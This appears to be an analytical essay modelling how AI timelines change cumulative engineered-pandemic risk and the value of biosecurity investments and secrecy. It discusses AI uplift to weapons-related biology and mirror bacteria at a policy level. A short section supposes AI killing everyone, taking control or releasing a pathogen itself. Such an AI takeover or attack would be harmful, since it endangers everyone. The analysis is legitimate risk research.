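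That calculation probably makes the short wait look safer than it is. If transformative AI is only 6 years away, AI must be improving very quickly, so it might save biologists much more than five years. Suppose that mirror bacteria become possible when AI is three-quarters of the way to transformative AI. The short wait then includes 1.5 years of exposure and the long one includes 6, which is the capability form again. A short wait avoids the danger of mirror bacteria only if something other than AI determines how soon they are made, such as money, slow laboratory work or the lack of anyone willing to try. At present all three seem to matter, and Wiblin suggests that only a national weapons programme would be close enough to success for AI's help to make a difference.

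The size of the hazard after the switch is even less certain than the date of the switch. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but the evidence that the bacteria could evade the immune system is weaker. The biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told him that immune evasion should not be hard to test in a laboratory, without building anything that brings mirror life closer. According to kz24.news, British scientific advisers have noted that the mirror structure might make it harder for the bacteria to infect ordinary cells. Building mirror bacteria would therefore not necessarily cause a pandemic, so the hazard depends on both the chance that someone builds them and the chance that they then cause one.

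### Where a delay falls

If the hazard rises with AI capability, the effect of a delay depends on when it happens as well as how long it lasts. The cumulative hazard on the 6-year path is 5.4%. A two-year pause at the very beginning, when the hazard is 0.3% a year, adds 0.6 percentage points, for a total of 6.0%. The same pause just before transformative AI arrives, when the hazard is 1.5% a year, adds 3 points, for a total of 8.4%. If progress is instead slower throughout, so that the same climb takes 8 years, the total is 7.2%.

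The late pause adds so much risk because attackers can still use existing AI models after companies stop training new ones. If the pause came with restrictions that cut the hazard rate from 1.5% to 0.5%, it would add 1 percentage point of risk instead of 3. If those restrictions outlasted the pause, they would also lower the hazard in later years.

In the calendar form, the stage at which developers pause makes no difference, because a two-year delay always adds two years at the end of the window, when the hazard is highest. Those two years add about 1.2 points after a 6-year wait and 7.3 points after a 24-year wait. In the one-off form, a delay adds nothing by itself, since the same steps still lie ahead. It might reduce the total if it gave governments time to prepare for the next step.

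### The time an attacker needs

All these calculations assume that a new capability raises the hazard immediately. In practice, an attacker has to learn that the capability exists, decide to use it, find equipment and perhaps practise for a long time. Nobody appears to have measured how long these steps take. Clancy tests a worst case in which many people can immediately use a new discovery for weapons, but he considers it implausible.

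If the hazard lags two years behind AI capability, it stays at 0.3% a year for the first two years. On the 6-year path, it reaches only 1.1% a year by the time transformative AI arrives, and the lag lowers the cumulative hazard from 5.4% to 3.4%. On the 24-year path, the lag lowers the cumulative hazard from 21.6% to 19.3%. The two reductions are similar in percentage points, but the first removes more than a third of the risk and the second about a tenth. With a lag of 6 years or more, the hazard on the 6-year path would not rise before transformative AI arrives, and the cumulative hazard would be 1.8%, as in the constant-rate model.

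This lag is one of the better reasons for optimism about short timelines, but it has limits. Accidents require no planning, so a laboratory could have one in its first week of using a new tool. Someone who already has the training and the motive may lack only one piece of advice. AI could also shorten the lag by helping with planning as well as biology. And an attacker who is still preparing when transformative AI arrives may continue, so the lag may only postpone the danger until after the window ends.

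Defences may take even longer to catch up. Clancy observes that beneficial technologies spread slowly around the world, while an engineered pandemic that starts in one advanced country would quickly cross borders. If attackers need two years to exploit a capability and health systems need ten to adapt, the dangerous period lasts about eight years, and a six-year wait could fall largely inside it.

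### Telling the forms apart

A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of a growth model, considers what would happen to the hazard if progress stopped for 1,000 years. The answer depends on which form the hazard takes. The commenter's intuition is that it would drop close to zero because nobody would be inventing dangerous new technologies, which corresponds to the one-off form. In the capability form, the hazard would stay where it was. In the calendar form, it would keep rising if its cause is the spread of existing skills and equipment, but not if its cause is new biological research.

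For engineered pandemics, the commenter's intuition seems mostly wrong, since existing skills and laboratories would still be dangerous. Some of the danger may be one-off, such as the months between an AI model's release and the repair of its safeguards, but there is no obvious reason for the rest to disappear. In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that stagnation is not safe once any risky technology exists, and that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero. Their result is about technology as a whole, so it doesn't show that faster AI alone would be safer.

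The effects of AI capability and calendar time are harder to separate, because AI models have improved every year. Moulange describes studies in which Anthropic measured how much its models helped biologists with doctorates on weapons-related tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped little, Claude 4 Opus helped meaningfully, and people using Claude 4.5 Opus came close to the company's critical threshold. The capability form predicts this increase in how much AI helps. But the studies don't show that the yearly hazard rose too, because they didn't measure how many people would attempt an attack.

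A better test would hold either AI capability or calendar time fixed. Researchers could repeat the same laboratory trial every year with the same old model. Any improvement would then come from the participants, the equipment or people's growing skill with AI, which are all effects of calendar time. Giving other participants the newest model in the same year would show the effect of capability. Neither comparison would measure motive. The best available evidence for that is probably the record of failed attempts and near misses. For example, suspicious orders for synthetic DNA might increase in the months after each major AI release and then fall again, as the one-off form predicts. They might instead rise to a new level and stay there, or climb steadily between releases.

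Forecasters could also help, at much lower cost. A survey could ask them to estimate the hazard in 2032 under fast AI progress, under slow progress, and with AI frozen at its present level. Forecasters who believe in the calendar form should give roughly the same answer to all three. Those who believe in the capability form should give a higher answer for fast progress than for slow, and an answer close to today's hazard for the freeze. An answer near zero for the freeze would indicate the one-off form. The Forecasting Research Institute's much higher catastrophe estimates under rapid AI progress are evidence against the calendar form, though they are not specific to pandemics.

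## When does the period of exposure end?

Every total so far counts risk only until the day transformative AI arrives. But a vaccine that an AI system designs that day protects nobody until factories have made it and clinics have given it to people. If working defences take three more years and the hazard is 1.5% a year in the meantime, those years would add 4.5 percentage points to the cumulative hazard, two and a half times as much as a 6-year wait at 0.3% a year.

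### Which event closes the window?

The period of exposure might end with human-level AI, superintelligence, very fast economic growth or the deployment of working defences. Only the defences protect people directly. The other three matter because they make defences possible, or show that the economy could produce them quickly.

Suppose human-level AI arrives after 6 years, superintelligence after 8, economic growth above 15% a year after 10 and working defences after 11. These dates are only illustrative, and the events could come in a different order.

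| Event that closes the window | Years from December 2026 | Cumulative hazard at 0.3% throughout | Cumulative hazard at 1.5% once human-level AI arrives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI | 6 | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Superintelligence | 8 | 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Growth above 15% a year | 10 | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Working defences | 11 | 3.3% | 9.3% |

Every row describes the same future, so two people could agree on all of its dates and still give totals that differ by a factor of five.

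The gap between human-level AI and superintelligence could be long. McAleese cites a 2014 survey that asked experts how soon superintelligence would follow machines able to do most human jobs as well as a typical person. The median answers were a 10% chance within 2 years and a 75% chance within 30. The survey is too old to be a good guide today. Still, if the gap did last 30 years, a pandemic risk of 0.3% a year would add 9 percentage points to the total.

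Governments could also widen the gap deliberately. The AI Futures Project proposes delaying superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If human-level AI still arrived after 6 years and raised the hazard to 1.5%, the cumulative hazard by December 2040 would be 13.8%. It would be lower if the slowdown also delayed the AI that helps attackers. Bostrom separates the date when AI becomes capable enough from the date of full deployment, and under many of his assumptions he favours a brief pause between them.

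Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) use the strictest definition in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They require AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and that people already use on a large scale. Superhuman AI that costs too much for everyday work would not count. This definition is a poor fit for pandemics because someone needs to design a pathogen or a vaccine only once, so the cost of running the AI hardly matters. Expensive AI could change the hazard years before cheap AI transforms the economy.

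The delay added to a forecast should depend on which event the forecast is for. It should be shorter for the transformation of the whole economy than for human-level AI, because that transformation would already include some of the new defences.

### Adding the years after arrival

The deployment delay, D, is the number of years between the arrival of transformative AI and working defences. If the residual hazard after arrival is r, and it drops to zero once the defences work, the cumulative hazard is

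H = hT + rD

where h is the hazard before arrival and T is the wait. With 0.3% a year before arrival and three years at 1.5% afterwards, H is 6.3% for the 6-year wait and 11.7% for the 24-year wait. The long wait is now less than twice as dangerous as the short one, instead of four times. The difference between them is still 5.4 points, because both waits lead to the same three dangerous years.

If the wait for AI is short, the three years between its arrival and the deployment of defences account for 71% of the cumulative hazard. An extra year before AI arrives adds 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for an extra year before defences are deployed. Anyone who expects AI soon therefore gains more from a better estimate of the deployment delay than from a more precise arrival date.

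Defences might also reduce the hazard without eliminating it. The next table shows the total risk from December 2026 to the end of 2100. In every row, the risk is 0.3% a year until transformative AI arrives.

| Hazard after transformative AI arrives | 6-year wait | 24-year wait | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero at once | 1.8% | 7.2% | 4.0 |
| 1.5% for 3 years, then zero | 6.3% | 11.7% | 1.9 |
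| 1.5% for 10 years, then zero | 16.8% | 22.2% | 1.3 |
| 1.5% for 3 years, then 0.03% | 8.3% | 13.1% | 1.6 |
| 1.5% for 3 years, then 0.3% | 25.8% | 25.8% | 1.0 |

In the bottom row, the arrival date makes no difference to the total, because both waits lead to 3 years at 1.5% and 71 years at 0.3%, only in a different order. An early arrival lowers the total only if AI eventually makes the world safer from pandemics than it is today.

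The delay could easily be shorter after the 24-year wait, since governments would have had longer to prepare. If defences took 1 year after the long wait but 5 years after the short one, the total risk would be 8.7% with the long wait and 9.3% with the short one. At these rates, the long wait is safer whenever it shortens the delay by more than 3.6 years.

History gives mixed evidence about how long the delay might be. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe how factories first used electricity just to replace steam-powered drives, and only later learned to reorganise production around it. They also note that Covid-19 vaccines were in large-scale use by late 2020, within a year of the outbreak becoming widely known. But the pandemic made those vaccines urgent, whereas ending the period of exposure would mean building defences before an attack. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, a forum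 discussion about a scenario of fast AI progress, doubts that this would happen, because even Covid-19 did not lead governments to invest massively in fast defences.

### The case for setting the hazard to zero

McAleese argues that an aligned superintelligence would, by definition, end the danger. It would not be a threat itself, and because it would be far more capable than people, it could eliminate every other existential risk.

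This shows at most that such a system could eliminate the risks. To do so, it would also need permission, factories and time, which intelligence does not guarantee. McAleese later makes the weaker claim that aligned superintelligence would probably improve humanity's chances of getting through dangerous advances in technology. His argument also concerns existential catastrophe. A system that reliably prevented extinction might still fail to prevent an epidemic that killed 100,000 people, so the residual hazard could be zero at one severity threshold and well above zero at a lower one.

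*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also treats humanity as safe once someone successfully deploys a superintelligent system. Yet the essay mentions that some biological capabilities might increase the danger briefly before reducing it permanently, and a model in which risk drops immediately to zero leaves out that temporary increase.

Clancy stops the count for a different reason. He assumes that once past trends are no longer a useful guide, faster science today makes no difference to how well life goes, so his comparison of policies excludes the later years. This is a sensible limit on what his model tries to predict, but pathogens could still be dangerous in those years.

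The difference matters because some of the events that end the period in Clancy's model would not much reduce the risk of a pandemic. His 2% yearly chance of leaving the current regime is made up of 1.6% for transformative AI, 0.3% for a major economic break and 0.08% for extinction from causes other than AI. He models the economic break on a change in productivity growth in the 1930s, and a change like that would do little to stop an epidemic. At a pandemic hazard of 0.3% a year, the chance that an epidemic comes first is 13% if all three events end the period and 16% if only transformative AI does.

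Clancy also allows that the period could end without AI, if ordinary science eventually finds solutions to the new dangers. As evidence, he shows that American funding for research on a disease roughly follows the deaths it causes. If ordinary science ended the hazard after 15 years, the 24-year total at 0.3% a year would fall from 7.2% to 4.5%, and the 6-year total would not change.

### The argument that AI makes the danger worse first

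*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026) argues against rushing to build superintelligence for protection against pathogens. Its author claims that nobody today can make a pathogen that would kill everyone, because the necessary science doesn't exist. AI will speed up science in general, which will bring that knowledge sooner. If it fits a century of progress into a decade, an attacker could have the knowledge by 2036, even if every AI model refuses to help directly. The danger would then last until a superintelligence could stop anyone from using the knowledge, which the author thinks would require the superintelligence to take control of the world.

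Some commenters reject the assumption that the hazard starts at zero. One guesses that a state with about $100 million could have built such a pathogen for decades, and that none has because no state wants to end the world. The commenter gives no evidence for the figure. But if the guess is right, the main danger of AI is that it could give an existing capability to people who would use it, and restricting what models will help with is more valuable than the author suggests. For epidemics that kill 100,000 people, the assumption is clearly wrong, since the median forecaster already puts the hazard above zero.

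More knowledge also doesn't automatically lead to more attacks. Transformer reports that the United States produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet the deadliest bioweapon attack in its modern history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Harvard's Belfer Center considers the need for laboratories, equipment and trained staff a real barrier still, but a weakening one. The risk over the next 10 years could therefore be higher than the record of the past 25 suggests.

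The author thinks it is impossible to advance biology while keeping people ignorant of only the dangerous parts. The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar point in a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, but he thought secrecy could keep a dangerous technology separate for perhaps half a decade. Clancy observes that several years of separation could be very valuable if transformative AI is near. In the running example, holding the hazard at 0.3% during the three years after arrival would lower the 6-year total from 6.3% to 2.7%.

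One commenter on the essay suggests steering AI towards defence, for example by collecting data and training models to monitor biological threats. Another compares the problem with cybersecurity, where developers can let defenders use a new model first so that they can fix the weaknesses it finds. This approach works better for software, because people can install a fix in minutes.

The weakest step is the claim that the balance between attack and defence doesn't matter. The author reasons that once the knowledge exists, the ability to cause extinction rises from zero to something above zero, whatever the balance. That is true, but the model requires an estimate of how far above zero the hazard rises. Three years at one in a million and three years at 1% are both consistent with the argument, but they call for very different responses.

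The claim about world control has a similar problem. Reducing the risk to exactly zero might well require stopping every person from misusing biology, and it is hard to see how people could do that and remain free. But air filtration, protective equipment and early detection could greatly reduce the hazard without controlling what anyone knows. *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* calls this approach "armor the sheep", as opposed to hunting down all the wolves. A small hazard that never ends would still add up over centuries, so the claim is more plausible over the very long run. Over the decades that AI forecasts cover, a large reduction would be enough to end most of the exposure.

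Even if the author is right that AI raises the yearly hazard at first, it can still lower the total over a longer period. Suppose that AI arrives after 6 years, raises the hazard to 1.5% a year for three years and then reduces it to zero. By December 2035 the cumulative hazard is 6.3%, compared with 2.7% in a world that stays at 0.3% a year without transformative AI. The world without AI reaches the same total in December 2047 and has a higher one from then on. If the dangerous period lasts ten years instead of three, the totals don't match until 2082.

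The author also observes that a shorter period between AI that speeds up biology and AI that controls everything would lower the biological risk but leave people less time to make the later AI safe. Whether hastening AI is worth it therefore depends on risks that the pandemic model doesn't include.

### Attack and defence after arrival

The deployment delay and the residual hazard both depend on whether advanced AI helps attackers or defenders more, and nobody knows which it will be. *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) discusses a RAND report on why biology still favours attackers. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Otto and SammyDMartin, 2025) examines whether defensive AI could counter hostile AI, and includes biosecurity among the defences it would need.

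The present balance between attack and defence is only a partial guide to the future one. An attacker might need only one successful pathogen, while defenders have to protect billions of people. But some defences work against many pathogens at once, and AI might make them much cheaper. It is better to vary the two inputs than to assume that attack or defence will prevail. Among the cases in the table above, the total for the 6-year wait ranges from 1.8% to 25.8%, a wider spread than changing the wait from 6 years to 24 produces. Someone who gives a single total has implicitly taken a position on the balance.

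### If AI itself is the catastrophe

The period of exposure would also end if AI killed everyone. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is a broader category than extinction.

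If there is a 20% chance that AI kills everyone as soon as it arrives, the three dangerous years afterwards happen in only 80% of futures, so they add 3.6 percentage points instead of 4.5. The cumulative hazard for the 6-year wait then falls from 6.3% to 5.4%, but only because AI has already killed everyone in the other 20% of futures.

The same applies if AI takes control without causing extinction. People might no longer be able to build pathogens, but their safety would depend on what the AI did. If the AI released a pathogen of its own, that would not count as an engineered pandemic in the model, because people did not make it. A low pandemic total is therefore reassuring only if a separate estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is also low.

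Adding the estimates of AI risk and pandemic risk can count some deaths twice. Axios points out that "doom" covers several paths, including people using AI to design biological weapons. If an estimate of AI risk includes those attacks, the deaths it shares with the pandemic total have to be subtracted from one of the two.

### When a pandemic delays AI

A severe pandemic could itself postpone transformative AI, which would lengthen the period of exposure. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders write that a pandemic could cause a recession, cut investment in chip factories, disrupt supply chains, make researchers less productive and kill some of the most important ones.

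"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" (2023) estimates a 5% chance that an engineered pandemic would delay transformative AI beyond 2042, and the same for a natural one, which leaves about a 90% chance that neither does. For engineered pandemics, the paper starts from published forecasts that implied roughly a 2% to 6% chance of a severe pandemic over 20 years. One input is Toby Ord's extinction estimate multiplied by ten, assuming that a pandemic able to derail AI is ten times as likely as one that kills everyone. The paper lowers the forecasts because AI might arrive first or suffer little delay, raises them because better biotechnology might increase the danger, and settles on 5%. This figure is a judgement, and it assumes that AI would arrive late in the 20 years. The paper advises readers who expect AI within 5 or 10 years to reduce it substantially. If the risk were spread evenly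 over the 20 years, it would be about 1.5% for a 6-year wait.

This feedback has little effect on the total. A delay to AI caused by an engineered epidemic doesn't raise the chance of at least one such epidemic, because the first has already happened. It does affect the number of epidemics and the chance that a worse one follows. A natural pandemic that delays AI can raise the chance of a first engineered one, but only slightly. A 5% chance of a five-year delay lengthens the average wait by three months, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points if the annual risk is 0.3% and about 0.4 points if it is 1.5%.

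How governments respond to a pandemic could matter more than how long it delays AI. Suppose an epidemic strikes one year into the 6-year wait and delays AI by two years. If the hazard is 1.5% a year for the three years after AI arrives, the delay raises the remaining cumulative hazard from 6.0% to 6.6%. If the epidemic also leads governments to take precautions that halve the hazard in every later year, the remaining cumulative hazard falls to 3.3%.

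The response to Covid-19 gives some support to both outcomes. Clancy cites research showing that about 5% of new academic papers after May 2020 concerned the disease, and that it attracted even more clinical trials than its potential death toll would predict. But a commenter on *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the United States is now less prepared for a pandemic than it was before Covid-19, because trust in public health authorities has collapsed and governments have cut their budgets. Besides a quick scientific response, preparing for the next pandemic requires public trust and money that lasts after the emergency ends.

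## Does the arrival of AI cancel the value of biosecurity investments?

A stockpile of masks protects people only from the time it is made and delivered until it wears out. If transformative AI ends the danger of engineered pandemics before the masks wear out, their remaining years are wasted. The stockpile's value therefore depends on how soon it is ready, how long it lasts and whether it still protects anyone after AI arrives.

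### Lag and lifetime

The lag, L, is the number of years before an investment starts to work, and the lifetime, N, is the number of years for which it then works. Suppose it removes a share s of a constant hazard h in every working year. Before AI arrives, it lowers the cumulative hazard by

B = s × h × U

where U is the expected number of useful years, meaning working years that come before AI.

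If the arrival date is known, U is easy to calculate. An investment with a 1-year lag and a 20-year lifetime has 5 useful years if AI arrives after exactly 6 years. If it halves a hazard of 0.3% a year, it removes 0.75 percentage points from a cumulative hazard of 1.8%. If AI arrives after 24 years, all 20 years are useful, and the investment removes 3 percentage points from a cumulative hazard of 7.2%. At a hazard of 1.5% a year, the reductions are five times as large. With a 10-year lag, the same investment would achieve nothing before a 6-year arrival and would have 14 useful years before a 24-year one.

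If the date is uncertain, each working year counts in proportion to the chance that AI has not arrived yet. With a constant yearly arrival rate λ, this gives

U = (e^(−λL) − e^(−λ(L + N))) / λ

For a median wait of 3 years, λ is about 0.231. The chance that AI has not arrived is about 79% after one year, when the investment starts to work, and 0.8% after 21 years, when it stops. Dividing the difference by λ gives 3.4 useful years.

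| Median wait for AI | 1-year lag, 20-year lifetime | 10-year lag, 20-year lifetime | 1-year lag, 5-year lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 3.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| 10 years | 10 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| 25 years | 15 | 11.6 | 4.5 |

Lengthening the lag from 1 year to 10 removes almost 90% of the benefit if the median wait for AI is 3 years, but only about a fifth if it is 25 years. Durability matters more when the wait is longer. A 20-year lifetime is worth more than three times as much as a 5-year one if the median wait is 25 years, but less than one and a half times as much if it is 3 years. Someone who expects AI soon should therefore pay extra for speed and very little for durability, at least if nothing after AI's arrival counts.

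Work that finishes after the median date for AI's arrival can still be valuable, because AI may arrive later still. The forum post *Enough about AI timelines* criticises people who give up projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for faster, worse ones, as if work finished after the median date counted for nothing. The arithmetic supports the criticism. With a 3-year median, a project with a 4-year lag and a 20-year lifetime has 1.7 expected useful years, half as many as one with a 1-year lag. If the slow project removes 30% of the hazard and the fast one removes 10%, the slow one prevents 50% more risk.

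Real investments differ widely in lag and lifetime. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who then ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy, told 80,000 Hours in August 2025 that reusable respirators have a shelf life of 20 years. Their lag is the time it takes to order and distribute them. He also favours disinfecting indoor air with propylene glycol, which theatres use in fog machines, and says there is already enough to treat nearly all industrial floor space in the United States. Here the lag is probably the time it takes to install equipment and persuade people to use it, and the protection lasts only while people keep supplying the chemical.

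Vaccine research has a longer lag, and nobody can be sure how long. Training a specialist is slow too. If a doctorate delays someone's useful work by 6 years instead of 1, it costs about two-thirds of the useful years with a 3-year median and about an eighth with a 25-year median. (That assumes the student contributes nothing while studying.)

Snyder-Beattie wants a crash programme of protective equipment, protected buildings, disease detection and medical countermeasures to be ready in about two and a half years. If the median time to transformative AI is 3 years, such a programme, started in December 2026 and lasting 20 years, would have 2.4 useful years. Taking 5 years to get ready would reduce that by 44%, to 1.35 years. With a 25-year median, the same delay would reduce the useful years by only 7%. Wiblin, who interviewed him, says the team thinks its plan could cut the risk of the worst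 biological catastrophes by at least half. Nobody has tested that figure, and it doesn't cover the plan's effect on the risk of an epidemic with 100,000 deaths.

If the hazard rises over time, a long lag reduces an investment's value by less than these figures suggest. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members develop advanced AI, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents combined with biological software could make misuse faster and easier. For example, if the hazard climbs evenly from 0.3% to 1.5% a year over a 6-year wait, an investment with a 4-year lag works for only the last two years, but those years contain 2.6 of the 5.4 percentage points of cumulative hazard, nearly half.

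### Cut-off, replacement and persistence

The useful-year figures count an investment's benefit only until the day AI arrives. This cut-off would be correct if AI immediately removed the danger, killed everyone, or helped attackers bypass the old defences.

Replacement means that AI provides the same protection the investment would have provided. Research is especially vulnerable to replacement. Suppose a team needs 10 years to develop a new kind of vaccine, but AI that could do the work in a year arrives after 5. The vaccine would then exist after 6 years even if no one funded the team. If the team needed only 4 years, funding it would make the vaccine available 2 years earlier. The AI that replaces the team doesn't have to be transformative, so the benefit of some research may end well before the exposure window does.

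AI can replace a design much faster than it can replace a warehouse full of equipment. Even if it invents a better mask on the day it arrives, the old masks keep their value until people have the new ones.

People can replace an investment too. If a government would have bought the same masks five years later, a philanthropist who buys them now might provide only five extra years of protection, however long the masks last. In the right-hand column of the table above, which covers this case, useful years range from 2.4 to 4.5 across the three medians. That is less than a twofold difference, compared with more than fourfold for the 20-year lifetime. Disagreement about AI timelines therefore matters much less for investments that only bring forward what someone else would have done.

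The calculation changes most if the benefit persists after AI arrives. Suppose the hazard is five times its old level for three years after arrival, as in the previous section's example. Removing a given share of the hazard during those three years then prevents as much risk as removing the same share during 15 ordinary years.

With a 3-year median and a 1-year lag, the investment has a 79% chance of being ready before AI arrives. Multiplying 15 by that chance gives about 12 baseline-year equivalents. Adding the 3.4 useful years before arrival brings the total to about 15, nearly four-fifths of which comes from a period that the cut-off calculation ignores. At a baseline of 0.3% a year, an investment that halves the hazard would lower the cumulative hazard by 2.3 percentage points instead of 0.5.

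| Median wait for AI | Benefit cut off at arrival | Benefit persists through 3 dangerous years | Benefit persists through 10 dangerous years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 3.4 | 15 | 42 |
| 10 years | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 25 years | 15 | 21 | 31 |

All figures are in baseline-year equivalents for an investment with a 1-year lag and a 20-year lifetime, assuming that the investment is abandoned if AI arrives before it is ready. If people finish it anyway, the 12 becomes about 14.

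If the most dangerous period lasts three years, the investment is no longer nearly worthless under short timelines, though it is still worth somewhat more under longer ones. If the period lasts ten years, the investment is worth most to someone who expects AI soonest, because longer timelines make a stockpile more likely to expire before the period begins. If the median wait for AI is 25 years, a stockpile that lasts 20 years has a 56% chance of expiring before AI arrives.

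Persistent danger adds little to the value of slow investments. With a 3-year median AI timeline and a 10-year investment lag, three years of persistent danger raise the total only from 0.4 to about 2, because the danger has usually passed before the investment is ready.

Whether a defence stays useful depends partly on how specific it is. A vaccine against one virus may be useless against a virus that AI helped someone design. A filter works on particles of a given size whatever they contain, and Snyder-Beattie says a good reusable respirator keeps out 99% of them. He doubts that future microscopic machines could burrow through filters, partly because each would have to carry enough energy to do so. More generally, he thinks defenders have a lasting advantage because pathogens cannot get through walls. That argument applies to diseases that spread between people or through the air, and only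 if people get behind the walls in time.

*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* gives some support to the view that biosecurity investments keep their value after AI arrives. If AI raises the danger until a superintelligence can end it, equipment that lasts through that period protects people when they need it most. But that period may never happen. Three dangerous years would add 12 to the 3.4, so someone who thinks three such years and none are equally likely should add about 6.

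### Clancy's discount rate

Clancy deals with the same problem by using a discount rate. His 2% yearly chance of a break with past trends leaves a chance, p, of 0.98 that they remain a useful guide for another year. The total value of the future is then the sum over all years t of

p^t × (value in year t if past trends continue) + (1 − p^t) × (value in year t after the break)

He assumes that the policy he is studying, a one-year pause in science, makes no difference after the break. The second half of the formula therefore cancels when he subtracts the value of one policy from another. This leaves a benefit in year t multiplied by 0.98^t, as if he had discounted it at 2% a year.

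Clancy discounts future welfare because he is uncertain how a policy will affect future people. He says he would count their welfare equally if he knew. For comparison, he cites a 0.2% rate from a report on the returns to productivity and a 1.4% rate that the charity evaluator GiveWell uses for similar kinds of uncertainty.

Most of Clancy's 2% comes from AI. An Open Philanthropy panel in 2023 gave chances between about 10% and 45% that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2043, which Clancy converts to yearly chances between 0.5% and 2.9%. He chose 1.6%, or a 27.5% chance by 2043. Many current forecasts give much shorter timelines. A contributor to the forum discussion *Broad Timelines* gives perhaps a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. That works out to about 11% a year for the first two and a half years and about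 15% a year for the next two and a half.

The next table keeps Clancy's 0.38% for breaks not caused by AI and replaces his AI forecast with others.

| AI forecast | Yearly discount rate | Weight on a benefit in 10 years | Weight on a benefit in 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clancy's assumption | 2% | 82% | 67% |
| 25-year median | 3.1% | 73% | 53% |
| 10-year median | 7.1% | 48% | 23% |
| 5-year median, as in *Broad Timelines* | 13% | 24% | 6% |
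| 3-year median | 21% | 10% | 1% |

A project that delivers the same benefit every year forever is worth 50 years of that benefit at a 2% discount rate, and between 7 and 8 years of it at 13%.

Clancy observes that a higher discount rate strengthens the case for pausing science, because the dangers of new biology may come before its benefits. A 13% rate strengthens it further if the dangers start soon. But in his main model the dangers start 15 years from now, and at 13% a harm that far away gets only about 12% of the weight of the same harm today. Most of the benefits and dangers of science would then come too late to count for much.

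A single discount rate is also wrong for someone who can't choose between forecasts. Suppose the 3-year and 25-year medians are equally likely, and benefits are discounted only for the chance that AI arrives first. A benefit 10 years away then gets an average weight of 43%, equivalent to a discount rate of about 8% a year. Over the following decade the equivalent rate falls to about 4%, because if AI hasn't arrived by year 10, the longer forecast is probably right. An investment with a 10-year lag has an average of 6 useful years across the two forecasts, compared with 0.4 under the 3-year median alone.

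For biosecurity, the more serious problem is that Clancy drops the second half of his formula by assuming that today's choices don't affect the value after AI arrives. If masks bought today would save lives in those years, that assumption is wrong, and discounting the masks at 13% or 21% treats them as worthless in the years when they might matter most.

### Should short timelines make people less careful with hazardous information?

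Hazardous information is knowledge that would help someone cause a pandemic. Publishing it is like making a harmful investment. The harm has a lag, because an attacker needs time to find and use the information, and a potentially endless lifetime, because nobody can take the information back.

If AI is close, there is a simple argument for relaxing secrecy. With a 2-year lag and a median AI arrival time of 3 years, a disclosure has about 2.7 expected years to do harm before AI arrives, compared with about 34 if the median is 25 years. If openness helps defenders work faster, and the harm is less than a tenth of what it would be with the longer median, people who expect AI soon should publish more. They might add that AI will soon work out the same facts anyway, so secrecy gains only a little time.

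The argument relies on counting harm only until AI arrives. If three years of fivefold hazard follow, and the disclosure raises the hazard by the same proportion as before, its harm is equivalent to about 16 baseline years with the 3-year median and 49 with the 25-year median. The short-timeline figure is now about a third of the long-timeline figure, instead of a twelfth. The disclosure might also raise the hazard by a larger proportion after AI arrives, because AI can supply skills that an attacker would previously have lacked. Snyder-Beattie fears that scientists might agree never to make mirror bacteria yet develop all the necessary components, and that AI might then guide someone through the remaining steps.

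A higher discount rate also reduces the benefits of disclosure. If defenders need 5 years to turn a published warning into a product and attackers need 2 years to exploit it, short timelines make publication look worse, because the defenders are more likely to run out of time. Short timelines favour openness only where the benefit comes sooner than the harm, which might happen if a company could close a gap in its screening within weeks. Even then, telling the company privately may achieve the same thing.

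Short timelines can also make secrecy more worthwhile. Suppose scientists can keep a discovery secret for five years, about as long as John von Neumann thought possible. The chance that AI arrives before the secret gets out is 69% with a 3-year median timeline and 13% with a 25-year median. If AI will bring strong defences, a temporary secret is therefore far more likely to last long enough under the shorter timeline. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* adds that faster science shortens the time between experts foreseeing a dangerous technology and almost anyone being able to use it. If so, a few months of secrecy could be a large part of the time available to prepare.

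Uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is another reason for caution. Someone who publishes a finding because they expect AI soon can't take it back if they are wrong, while someone who withholds it can still release it later if AI turns out to be close. The strongest argument for less caution is that it makes little sense to go to great lengths to protect a fact that anyone can already get from a public AI model. That argument holds only if today's models already provide the fact, and a forecast that they will in three years isn't enough.

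### Moving people into biosecurity

Ajeya argues that short AI timelines are compatible with putting more people into biosecurity. In October 2025 she suggested that some generalists, people good at running organisations, analysing problems and getting things done, should leave AI safety and policy for biosecurity. She puts existential risk at 20% to 30% from AI and 1% to 3% from biology, but argues that far fewer people work on biological risk. She also thinks much of the work needed is straightforward, such as building organisations that stockpile protective equipment, detect pathogens or develop ways to sterilise air and surfaces.

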